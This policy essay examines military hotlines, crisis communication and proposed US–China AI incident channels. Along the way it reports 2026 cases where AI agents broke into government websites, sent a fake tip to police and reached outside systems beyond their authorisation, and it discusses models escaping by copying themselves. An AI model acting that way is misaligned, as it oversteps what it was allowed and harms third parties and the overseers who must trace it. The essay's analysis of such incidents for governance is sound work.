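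The military telephone link has reportedly worked at least once during a period of tension. In the autumn of 2020, American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack before the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told his Chinese counterpart that none was coming, as Ruhl recounts. China had reason to take this call because Milley was offering reassurance, not asking for an explanation or an apology.

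In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled planned talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. The Pentagon said China had "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior-level dialogues since then, according to Huang and colleagues. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who did not take the call.

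The two presidents agreed in November 2023 to restore the military contacts, and the maritime meetings resumed the following April. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, after only one round. But it kept the restored military contacts going despite the dispute, and regional commanders spoke by video that September. The talks it suspended were ones that Washington had pressed for and that had little to do with preventing collisions in the near term.

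China mainly explains its refusals by blaming the United States for the problem. Its defence ministry said it refused the balloon call because the United States had attacked a civilian airship and so had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue. In June 2023 the next defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the way to avoid dangerous encounters was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace. Some Chinese analysts add that better safety rules would encourage more American surveillance near China by making it less risky. They think that answering the phone would help the United States manage the consequences of its own provocations.

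Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a less confrontational account in an interview published as Mishra's *China* (2024). He thinks a major reason for China's reluctance is its disagreement with Western countries about what counts as risky military behaviour. He also says that when Beijing fears escalation, it typically prefers to communicate privately and directly with the other government. If so, an unanswered call might mean that Beijing is less worried than Washington thinks. Not all Chinese military thinkers dislike the American–Soviet approach. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, has cited the 1972 naval agreement as a model for managing US–China competition.

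The way Beijing routes messages may also slow its answers. Zhao describes a communications directorate at the leadership compound, Zhongnanhai, that reportedly receives defence hotline messages first and then decides which military office gets them. An American general who uses the line may therefore reach an office that can only forward his message. Even the defence minister does not command China's forces, which answer to a party commission led by Xi Jinping. By contrast, Zhao says, American space officials can warn their Chinese counterparts of satellite collisions directly, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy.

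### What answered calls have in common

Officials' decision to use a hotline in an emergency may depend on whether the line carries routine traffic, whether the person who answers has authority, whether taking part looks like admitting fault, and whether both sides want to avoid or stop fighting.

| Episode | Routine traffic | Person reached | Seems to concede fault? | Both want calm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
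| USS Liberty, June 1967 | Daily tests only | Head of government | No | Yes | Prompt notice and reply |
| EP-3, April 2001 | Ordinary embassy contact | Nobody at first | Yes | Probably | Hours of silence |
| Milley's call, 2020 | Little | Top general | No | Yes | Reassurance delivered |
| BrahMos, March 2022 | Weekly calls | Nobody, as far as is known | Yes | Yes | No known prompt warning |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Little | Nobody | Yes | No fighting to stop | Call refused |
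| India–Pakistan, 7 May 2025 | Weekly calls | Pakistani military | Possibly | No | Pakistan rebuffed India |
| India–Pakistan, 10 May 2025 | Weekly calls | Senior general | No | Yes | Ceasefire |

Routine use only partly explains whether a hotline works in a crisis. The Indian and Pakistani generals' weekly calls were equally routine in all three episodes, but the results differed. The Washington–Moscow line had carried almost nothing except tests before June 1967, yet it worked well after the attack on the Liberty. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea stopped answering the several telephone lines it used for daily communication with South Korea from February 2016 until January 2018, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park. Practice did help on 10 May 2025, when the Indian and Pakistani generals arranged a ceasefire in under an hour and a half.

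A hotline's usefulness also depends on the authority of the people using it. Kosygin could tell Egypt about the American aircraft because he was head of government. A duty officer can receive a warning at any hour, but can't halt an attack or promise that no second missile will follow. A line for accidents therefore needs somebody on duty at all hours with permission to pass on bad news, while a line for ending a war needs somebody who can give orders. The generals' line can serve both purposes because a junior officer is always on duty and can fetch the general, though the general still needs political approval for anything important.

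The clearest difference between these cases is whether using the hotline risked accepting blame. Officials used it promptly after the Liberty attack, in 2020 and on 10 May 2025, when nobody had to accept blame, but stayed silent in 2001, 2022 and 2023, when a call or an answer could have looked like an admission of fault. Arden's officials had the same fear in the invented port case. It could also discourage communication in a real AI incident, because the government with the most useful information will usually be the one whose system, or whose company's system, has malfunctioned.

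The desire for calm also matters, but it is hard to measure fairly. It is circular to infer from two governments' talks that they wanted calm, and then use that wish to explain the talks. For 10 May 2025 there is separate evidence, since both governments publicly confirmed the ceasefire. For other cases the judgement rests on what leaders later said about themselves. The BrahMos accident shows that wanting calm does not guarantee that a hotline will be used, since neither India nor Pakistan wanted a war that evening. Seven episodes are too few to show how much each condition matters, and they are not a representative sample because they became public partly for being dramatic.

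### When leaders use another route

Sceptics expect leaders who want to talk to find a way without a hotline, and leaders often have. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban Missile Crisis without one. Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in private, and Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow because that was faster than a coded telegram. Brezhnev also used his ambassador to communicate in 1973. Before the United States and China had direct contacts, Beijing sent messages through Pakistan and Romania. If other routes work this well, an unused hotline may be weak evidence that two governments weren't communicating.

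The argument is convincing for crises that last several days. In South Asia the third party has usually been the United States. Miller describes frantic American diplomacy during the Kargil fighting, and in 2002 American diplomats thought that India and Pakistan both needed the United States to provide a way out. Both countries had reason to listen to Washington, but no outside power has comparable influence over both the United States and China. Zhao also says that intermediaries are politically sensitive for Beijing in a Taiwan crisis because it treats the island as an internal matter.

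Other routes are also much less useful after an accident. A mediator can spend several days carrying offers, proposing a ceasefire or pressing both sides to accept it. In the hour after the BrahMos missile landed, Pakistan needed to know whether India had fired it deliberately and whether more were coming. Only Indian officials could answer, so another route would not have helped unless they were willing to use it.

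## Whether AI differs too much for the record to apply

The older agreements cover missiles, warships, reactors, rivers and border patrols. Governments own or control these things and can usually see and count them. Someone could therefore accept what the historical cases show and still doubt that they apply to AI.

The argument for doubt is that AI agreements would face a combination of problems that no nuclear or naval agreement has faced, though some faced one or two of them. Radar can show where a missile came from, but a break-in by an AI agent looks just like one by a spy or a saboteur. The agent can finish its work in minutes, while investigators may need weeks to trace it. A private company holds the evidence of what the agent was doing and may not have examined it. If the company does examine it, an honest report would reveal to a rival what the model can do and which defences it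 defeated. Armed forces also want AI most when war is close, which is when a promise to limit its use would matter.

AI companies disclosed several accidents in 2026 that help to test these points.

### Months between event and notice

Early on 19 June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, hacked an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Before the hack, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare website.

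Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next using emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message about 35 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

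| Stage | Length | Could a line between governments have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | No |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | Only if OpenAI had told its own government |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Yes |

A hotline would have helped with about a tenth of the 92 days. For most of the rest, OpenAI either did not know about the breach or knew but had not yet told Australia. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have notified the government more promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). This happened between an American company and a close ally of the United States, with no crisis to make anyone cautious.

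Anthropic's accidents show similar delays. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen webpages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted an invented tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

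The longest known delay concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers in January 2026. Anthropic did not discover this until August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, but had overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no further cases as serious as the four already known.

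AI developers may not notice an incident when it happens, whereas Soviet officers in 1983 knew about their false missile alarm at the time and chose to keep quiet. A promise to report an incident "within hours" usually means within hours of discovering it, so OpenAI could have kept such a promise and still told Australia 54 days after the breach. The 1973 standoff in the Mediterranean lasted less than four weeks, so a notice that late would have arrived about a month after the danger had passed.

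The risk that an AI incident goes unnoticed is a more important difference from the nuclear record than speed. An agent may do its damage too quickly for any warning, as the BrahMos missile did. A call would still have been useful in the hour after the missile landed, but a state can make such a call only if someone knows that an incident has happened.

The delays are probably longest for the incidents that matter least in a crisis. The false tip in Philadelphia, for example, was not going to lead anyone to disperse missiles. If an agent stopped the cranes in a large port, the port's operators would notice at once, and the victim's government might know before the developer did. The first useful message would then be a question from the victim. The American–Soviet accidents agreement, which also covered unidentified objects on each side's own warning screens, is a partial precedent. A developer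 given a time and an internet address can search its records much faster than one that must look through 481 million transcripts without knowing whether there is anything to find.

### Telling an accident from an attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an accident that would be particularly hard to explain to a rival. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

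If a Chinese state laboratory had run that test and the model had reached an American company, investigators in Washington would have found a government body running a powerful hacking system against American computers, with safeguards disabled and internet access. That evidence would have been as consistent with an attack as with a careless test.

An AI developer can offer evidence that the owner of a stray missile usually lacks. In the four incidents Anthropic reviewed, the transcripts showed that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. India could only assert that its missile launch was accidental, whereas a developer could show the instructions it gave and each step the model took.

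A rival still has to believe the transcript. The developer holds the only copy and could alter it, and a full transcript might reveal hacking methods that the developer's government wants to keep secret. A crisis makes both problems worse. Transcripts give an honest government more to say than India had in 2022, but they don't solve the old problem that a deliberate attacker would also claim an accident.

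AI could also make messages less believable. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, says simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. If officials can't trust a voice on the telephone or a video statement, the improvised routes leaders have often used instead of hotlines become less reliable. A closed line that both sides test every day would then be more useful than it was in 1963, because a message on it is harder to fake.

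### Companies with something to hide

Many American nuclear power stations belong to private companies, so private ownership separates AI from the nuclear record less than it might seem to. These companies must tell the national regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. The United States and China are both parties to a convention, adopted after Chernobyl in 1986, that requires a state to notify other states that a serious accident might affect. News can therefore pass from a company to its government and on to a rival if the company has a legal duty to report and the event is easy to recognise. An AI agent quietly reading files on a foreign server is harder to recognise than a release of radiation because it does not set off instruments.

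AI companies have also been more forthcoming about their accidents than governments usually are about military ones. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of theirs within months, and ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports a further disclosure on 2 October. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offers to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such events.

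This openness might not last through a confrontation. A government could order its companies to stay silent, and the companies would also fear lawsuits and lost contracts. A badly timed announcement could also do harm. The Australian documents show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. In a crisis between rivals, newspapers in the victim state might report a company's blog post before the state's generals had received any official explanation.

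A harder problem is that reporting an incident can reveal weaknesses to a rival. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and told each agency, but it kept the organisations' names and many details out of the public report to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world effects minimal. If Anthropic was reluctant to publish details of minor cases, a government would be more reluctant to tell a rival about a serious one.

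Soviet leaders faced a similar choice over their false alarm in 1983, but describing a software flaw carries a further risk because many organisations may use the same program. A description that helps one victim fix the flaw also helps that victim's government hack other organisations that use the program.

But a notice can be useful while revealing fairly little. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It listed what the model had read and created there, and said it had found no sign of continuing access. That was enough for the agency to start looking for the flaw. OpenAI did not explain in the email how it had built or trained the agent. A rival receiving such a notice would still learn that the agent could do this, but it could have learned that from its own damaged server.

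### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the most alarming episode of 2026, an AI-generated intelligence report almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article for The Intercept. The episode did not involve a runaway agent. The facts come from a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four people familiar with the events.

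In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays the account of CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report.

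Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had no immediate comment. The account therefore rests on anonymous sources, though more than one supports its main points.

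AI produced the false claim, and AI-written formatting made it look like ordinary intelligence. People did the rest: the analyst accepted the answer, other officials passed it on, and commanders acted on it before anyone had checked its origin. People also caught the mistake. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI output.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. A boarding could have led to shooting, or only to a furious protest and an apology. American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, and a search in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients. AI seems to have made this kind of error faster to produce and harder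 to recognise in 2026.

A promise to keep humans in charge would not have prevented this, since humans made every decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that such pledges draw attention away from a subtler danger, that AI gives leaders false confidence in their information. An incident channel might have helped if the boarding had begun, because American officials could have explained the error while Chinese commanders were deciding how to respond. But it is doubtful that the Americans would have used it, because they would have had to admit that a chatbot had misled them, and the hotline cases suggest that officials avoid calls in which they must admit fault.

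### What a crisis does to the temptation

The fifth reason for doubt is that armed forces need AI more in a crisis. American policy already gives speed great weight. In Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), an anonymous Pentagon official describes the goal as tools that help troops identify targets faster and so speed up strikes. The article also reports that Trump dropped an AI executive order hours before he was expected to sign it, because he feared it might reduce the American lead over China. A government that won't accept a modest domestic rule for fear of falling behind is unlikely to keep a demanding promise to a rival it expects to fight.

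In the repeated game described earlier, a government that gives the next round a weight of 0.9 will keep its promise until the payoff from cheating once exceeds 21, seven times the reward for a round of keeping it. At a weight of 0.5, the limit is only 5. A greater military need for AI may not break an agreement by itself, but it becomes much more dangerous if the crisis also makes leaders care less about the future.

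Nuclear limits were harder to break quickly than AI limits would be. Neither superpower could build many extra missiles in a week, so secretly exceeding a cap offered little help in a crisis that might be over before the missiles were ready. A government can move computers from civilian work to military planning in hours. It can also drop a rule requiring a person to approve each target, and its rival would see no new equipment. The closest precedent for a limit that can be broken this quickly is probably the ban on aiming weapons at sea, which Soviet crews ignored in October 1973 while they followed the rules against collisions.

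This part of the objection is persuasive for promises about how armed forces use AI, but much less so for a promise to report an escaped agent, because hiding the agent does not help a state fight.

### Checking AI limits without inspectors

AI differs most from the older subjects of arms control in how compliance can be verified. Verifying a cap on AI training would probably rely on tracking the specialised chips that training needs in large numbers. Inspectors could count the chips, follow them from factory to data centre, and check on site how they were connected and what jobs they were running. Between visits, sealed instruments could record electricity use or network traffic. Satellites could look for new buildings, power lines and heat from cooling equipment. Interviews with engineers could reveal projects missing from the records.

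| Method | What it can show | What happens if the host expels inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing a country or company has | The last count remains useful but gradually goes out of date |
| Data-centre visits | Which chips are present and what they are running | They stop |
| Instruments left on site | Activity between visits | They work until the host disconnects them or withholds the data |
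| Satellites | Large new sites, power supplies and heat | They continue |
| Staff interviews | Hidden projects and false records | They stop, leaving only leaks and defectors |

On-site monitoring instruments depend on the host state's cooperation. In February 2021 Iran let the IAEA's cameras at some of its nuclear sites keep running but stopped handing over the recordings. In June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed. An instrument inside a rival's data centre would depend on its host in the same way, even if it could be read remotely.

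Satellites would keep working, but they reveal less about AI than they did about missiles. A missile submarine has a known number of launch tubes, while a data centre training a dangerous new model may look the same from above as one answering customers' questions. Satellites could help enforce a limit on the number or size of large sites, but they could not confirm that a developer had tested a model before release or kept a human in a chain of command. When New START lost its inspections, each side could still watch the other's launchers from space. The parties to an AI agreement that lost its inspections would have much less to watch.

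How quickly a loss of inspections becomes dangerous depends on the number of chips. Suppose a rule caps any training run at C = 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If a site has N chips and each performs r useful operations a second, the time needed to reach the cap is

**t = C/(N × r)**

A site with 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to reach the cap. If the host expelled inspectors for four weeks, a run started on the first day would reach about a tenth of the cap before they returned. A site with a million of these chips would reach the cap in 29 days.

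An inspection of the smaller site just before a crisis would give reassurance throughout the crisis. The greater danger there would be a long breakdown like the one that ended New START. At the larger site, expelling inspectors even briefly could allow a serious breach. The calculation assumes that the last count was complete and that no run was already under way. It also becomes less reliable as a country makes more of its own chips, because foreign manufacturers' sales records then cover less of its supply.

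### When both sides want the model contained

Supporters of AI agreements answer most of these objections by arguing that rivals share an interest in stopping a model that has escaped its developer's control. If the model copies itself onto rented computers in several countries, each government needs the others' help to find and shut down every copy.

The reply is stronger than a general appeal to common danger because it gives a government a specific reason to call its rival. India called Pakistan about its stray helicopter in 2011, when it needed the crew back. Similarly, if an American model were running on servers in Shanghai, only Chinese authorities could lawfully seize those servers. The American government would need their help, and that need might outweigh its wish to hide the mistake.

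In the accidents of 2026, models reached outside systems during tests and internal work, and the harm fell mainly on the owners of those systems. The developer could stop its own model without the victim's help, so reporting the accident brought it little but blame. The shared interest is therefore weakest for the kind of accident that has happened. It is strongest when a developer needs the victim's help to stop its model, which nobody has yet had to manage.

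An escaped model may also be valuable to a rival state. If a copy reached a server there, the rival's engineers could study or use a system that cost billions of dollars to build. Asking the rival to delete the copy would reveal its location, and the rival might well shut down the running program but keep the files. Reactor fallout has no such value, which is one reason the India–Pakistan promise about nuclear sites is an imperfect guide to containing escaped models.

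Rivals could still share ways to keep AI models from escaping human control, much as the United States publicly described coded locks for nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite that case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and argue that a state could share a technique that stops models from copying or improving themselves without approval, if sharing it lowers the danger for everyone and reveals no commercial or military secrets.

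### Which technical work rivals can share

Whether a technique meets those conditions depends on the kind of work. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of technical cooperation against four risks:

- The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It may help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It may expose sensitive information.
- It may give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a way into software or equipment that the two sides build together.

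Bucknall and colleagues find shared protocols and research on ways to verify what others are doing with AI particularly suitable for cooperation. They compare only the risks and leave the benefits to later work, so they do not claim that these are the best areas overall.

Their examples show why some other safety work is more dangerous to share. Training models on human feedback was partly a safety technique, but it also made the models perform better. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. By comparison, a better way to count chips does not make any model more capable, and a common format for incident reports reveals little about the system that caused the incident.

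Rival states can accept joint research on verification much more easily than verification itself. Their scientists can design a tamper-proof seal together without either country letting the other's inspectors into a data centre. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check limits on nuclear tests while their governments were rivals. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. That required access, but the scientists could keep using what they learned after they went home.

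Shared protocols need even less contact. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which the parties work jointly, from coordination, in which they pursue an agreed goal separately. Two governments that have adopted the same report format can keep using it without meeting. If relations collapse, their officials will still know what a report should contain, though having the format won't give either government a reason to send one.

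## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have made few public agreements on AI. Since 2024 they have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, started an AI dialogue and said they will set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials say that at one meeting the two countries also promised to keep humans involved in military decisions, but China's account of that meeting does not include this promise.

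### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed to seriously want an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But when the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to four people who attended. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

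The two governments wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk, led by the National Security Council and the State Department. Beijing put its foreign ministry in charge and saw them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which suggests that the AI talks may also be vulnerable to wider disputes.

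In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which both governments announced. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says five years of unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua talks laid the groundwork for this statement. The promise is short and fairly clear, but it probably required neither country to change its plans, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

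The Geneva talks never had a second round. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the channel ended when the American administration changed in January 2025, mainly because of how it was staffed. So the first official AI channel between the two countries lapsed without any crisis. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

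### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman said they had agreed "to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date for the talks. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, written the following week, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. But Bessent had already spoken publicly about such talks, and Malay Mail (2026) reported the Chinese announcement as confirming his remarks.

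The first round took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held it "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials were therefore handling AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs.

After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

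| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

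The two texts match closely enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording. They differ mainly over the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials still did in November. The difference matters little while Trump uses "SI" for all AI. It could matter more under a later president, if an official took the term literally and decided that an ordinary runaway agent was not an "SI incident".

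The governments also describe their relationship differently. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) called for "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese text of September adds "respect" before "fairness" and "reciprocity". Beijing often uses "respect" to mean not interfering with what it considers its core interests, above all Taiwan. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two accounts of the May summit and concludes that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. If Beijing regards AI cooperation as part of a respectful relationship, it could treat an American arms sale to Taiwan as a reason to suspend that cooperation.

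The September agreement on military communications is separate from the AI channel. The Chinese ministry says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in a paragraph after its eight numbered results. American and Chinese officers discussed this in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon's account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions additional channels for managing a crisis but no signing. Two weeks later, *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026) reported that disagreement inside the American administration was slowing the talks. It is a Russian article relaying the South China Morning Post.

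### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during a regional economic summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. Lawder and Chiacu quote him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
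- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises would apply differently to the same attack. Suppose a general orders a thousand drones to attack an island, and the drones then choose their own targets. The first version would require a person to take part in each choice of target. The second would do so only if choosing a target counts as a "major" action. The last would allow the attack because a human launched the operation. All three require only human involvement, whereas the Lima statement calls for human control. An officer who approves whatever the computer recommends is involved, as were the Americans who nearly boarded the Chinese ship.

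China's account mentions no agreement on military AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said in November that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's advice, not as something Trump accepted. Xi had already said in Washington in September that AI's development should be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). His November remark is therefore consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

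Bessent may still be right. He spoke about the AI dialogue in May before China confirmed it, and governments often leave things out of their summaries. But a commander in either country who wanted to know what the two presidents had ruled out could rely only on Bessent's television interview, in which he gave three answers.

Trump described a different result to NBC. He said that he and Xi both favored having "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

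### What nobody has said about the incident channel

Each government's public list describes the incident channel in one sentence. Neither sentence specifies which incidents qualify or, as Berkowitz noted, what each side would tell the other. In a 10 November speech reported by The Straits Times, Bessent said only that the channel was for "serious incidents" and that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

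Whether accidents like those of 2026 would be covered depends on how "AI incident" is defined. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese health agency, as OpenAI's did in Australia, most people would call that an AI incident. It is less clear whether the false report about the Chinese ship would qualify. No AI system touched anything Chinese, yet the mistake came closer to causing a clash between armed forces than any of the break-ins did. An agent that a government finds in its own networks and cannot trace is another uncertain case. It is also unclear from the announcements whether a government may use the channel to ask about an incident as well as to admit responsibility for one.

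Neither government has said which office will answer alerts sent through the channel. Bessent pressed for the channel at the trade talks before the September summit, and China's commerce ministry announced the first round of the dialogue. Finance and trade officials can negotiate an agreement, but an overnight alert about an AI agent in a power grid would have to reach engineers quickly and, during a standoff, military commanders too. The officials who led the Geneva talks came from different offices on both sides, so no office has established responsibility for the subject.

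There is no published deadline for sending an alert. There are also no public rules about what happens next, such as whether the recipient must acknowledge the message, whether the sender must hand over records of what the system did, or whether either side should hold back while the other investigates. The announcements also don't mention companies, although a company would usually learn of an accident first.

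Some of these gaps may be harmless. The 1963 hotline agreement did not define which events justified a message, and it did not need to, because the leaders could write about anything. A duty officer has less freedom. Unless a rule covers the event, he has to ask permission to send bad news to a rival, which gives his superiors time to decide against it. The two governments may also have settled more in private than they have announced. Secrecy would not stop the channel from working as long as its operators knew the rules.

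### The four tests so far

| Commitment | In force? | Carried out on schedule? | Used in a crisis? | Changed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | A political statement with no known withdrawal | No scheduled duties | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Announced by both governments | Met in September; November round unconfirmed | No crisis yet | Too early to tell |
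| AI incident channel, 2026 | Both promised to establish it | No public start date | No known alert | No evidence |
| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Announced by the American side only | No scheduled duties | Unknown | Unknown |

The legal test barely applies to these commitments, because none of them is a treaty and a government could abandon any of them without breaking the law. Kelly and colleagues wrote as the September summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement. When India stopped carrying out the Indus Waters Treaty, it had to invent a legal status for the treaty, but either party to the AI dialogue could stop scheduling meetings without any legal step.

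The schedule is easier to check because the two governments set a date. Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. By early December, it was not publicly clear whether officials had held the November round or whether anyone could yet send an alert. One missed date would not mean much, since meetings get postponed for routine reasons. A second and third would start to resemble what happened with the Geneva talks.

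Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The known topic is trade. The two countries have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced an AI agenda for Miami.

### Chip controls in the week of the summit

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington was restricting China's AI industry in the same week that it wanted to discuss AI safety, which made this a small, unplanned test of whether safety talks can be insulated from other disputes.

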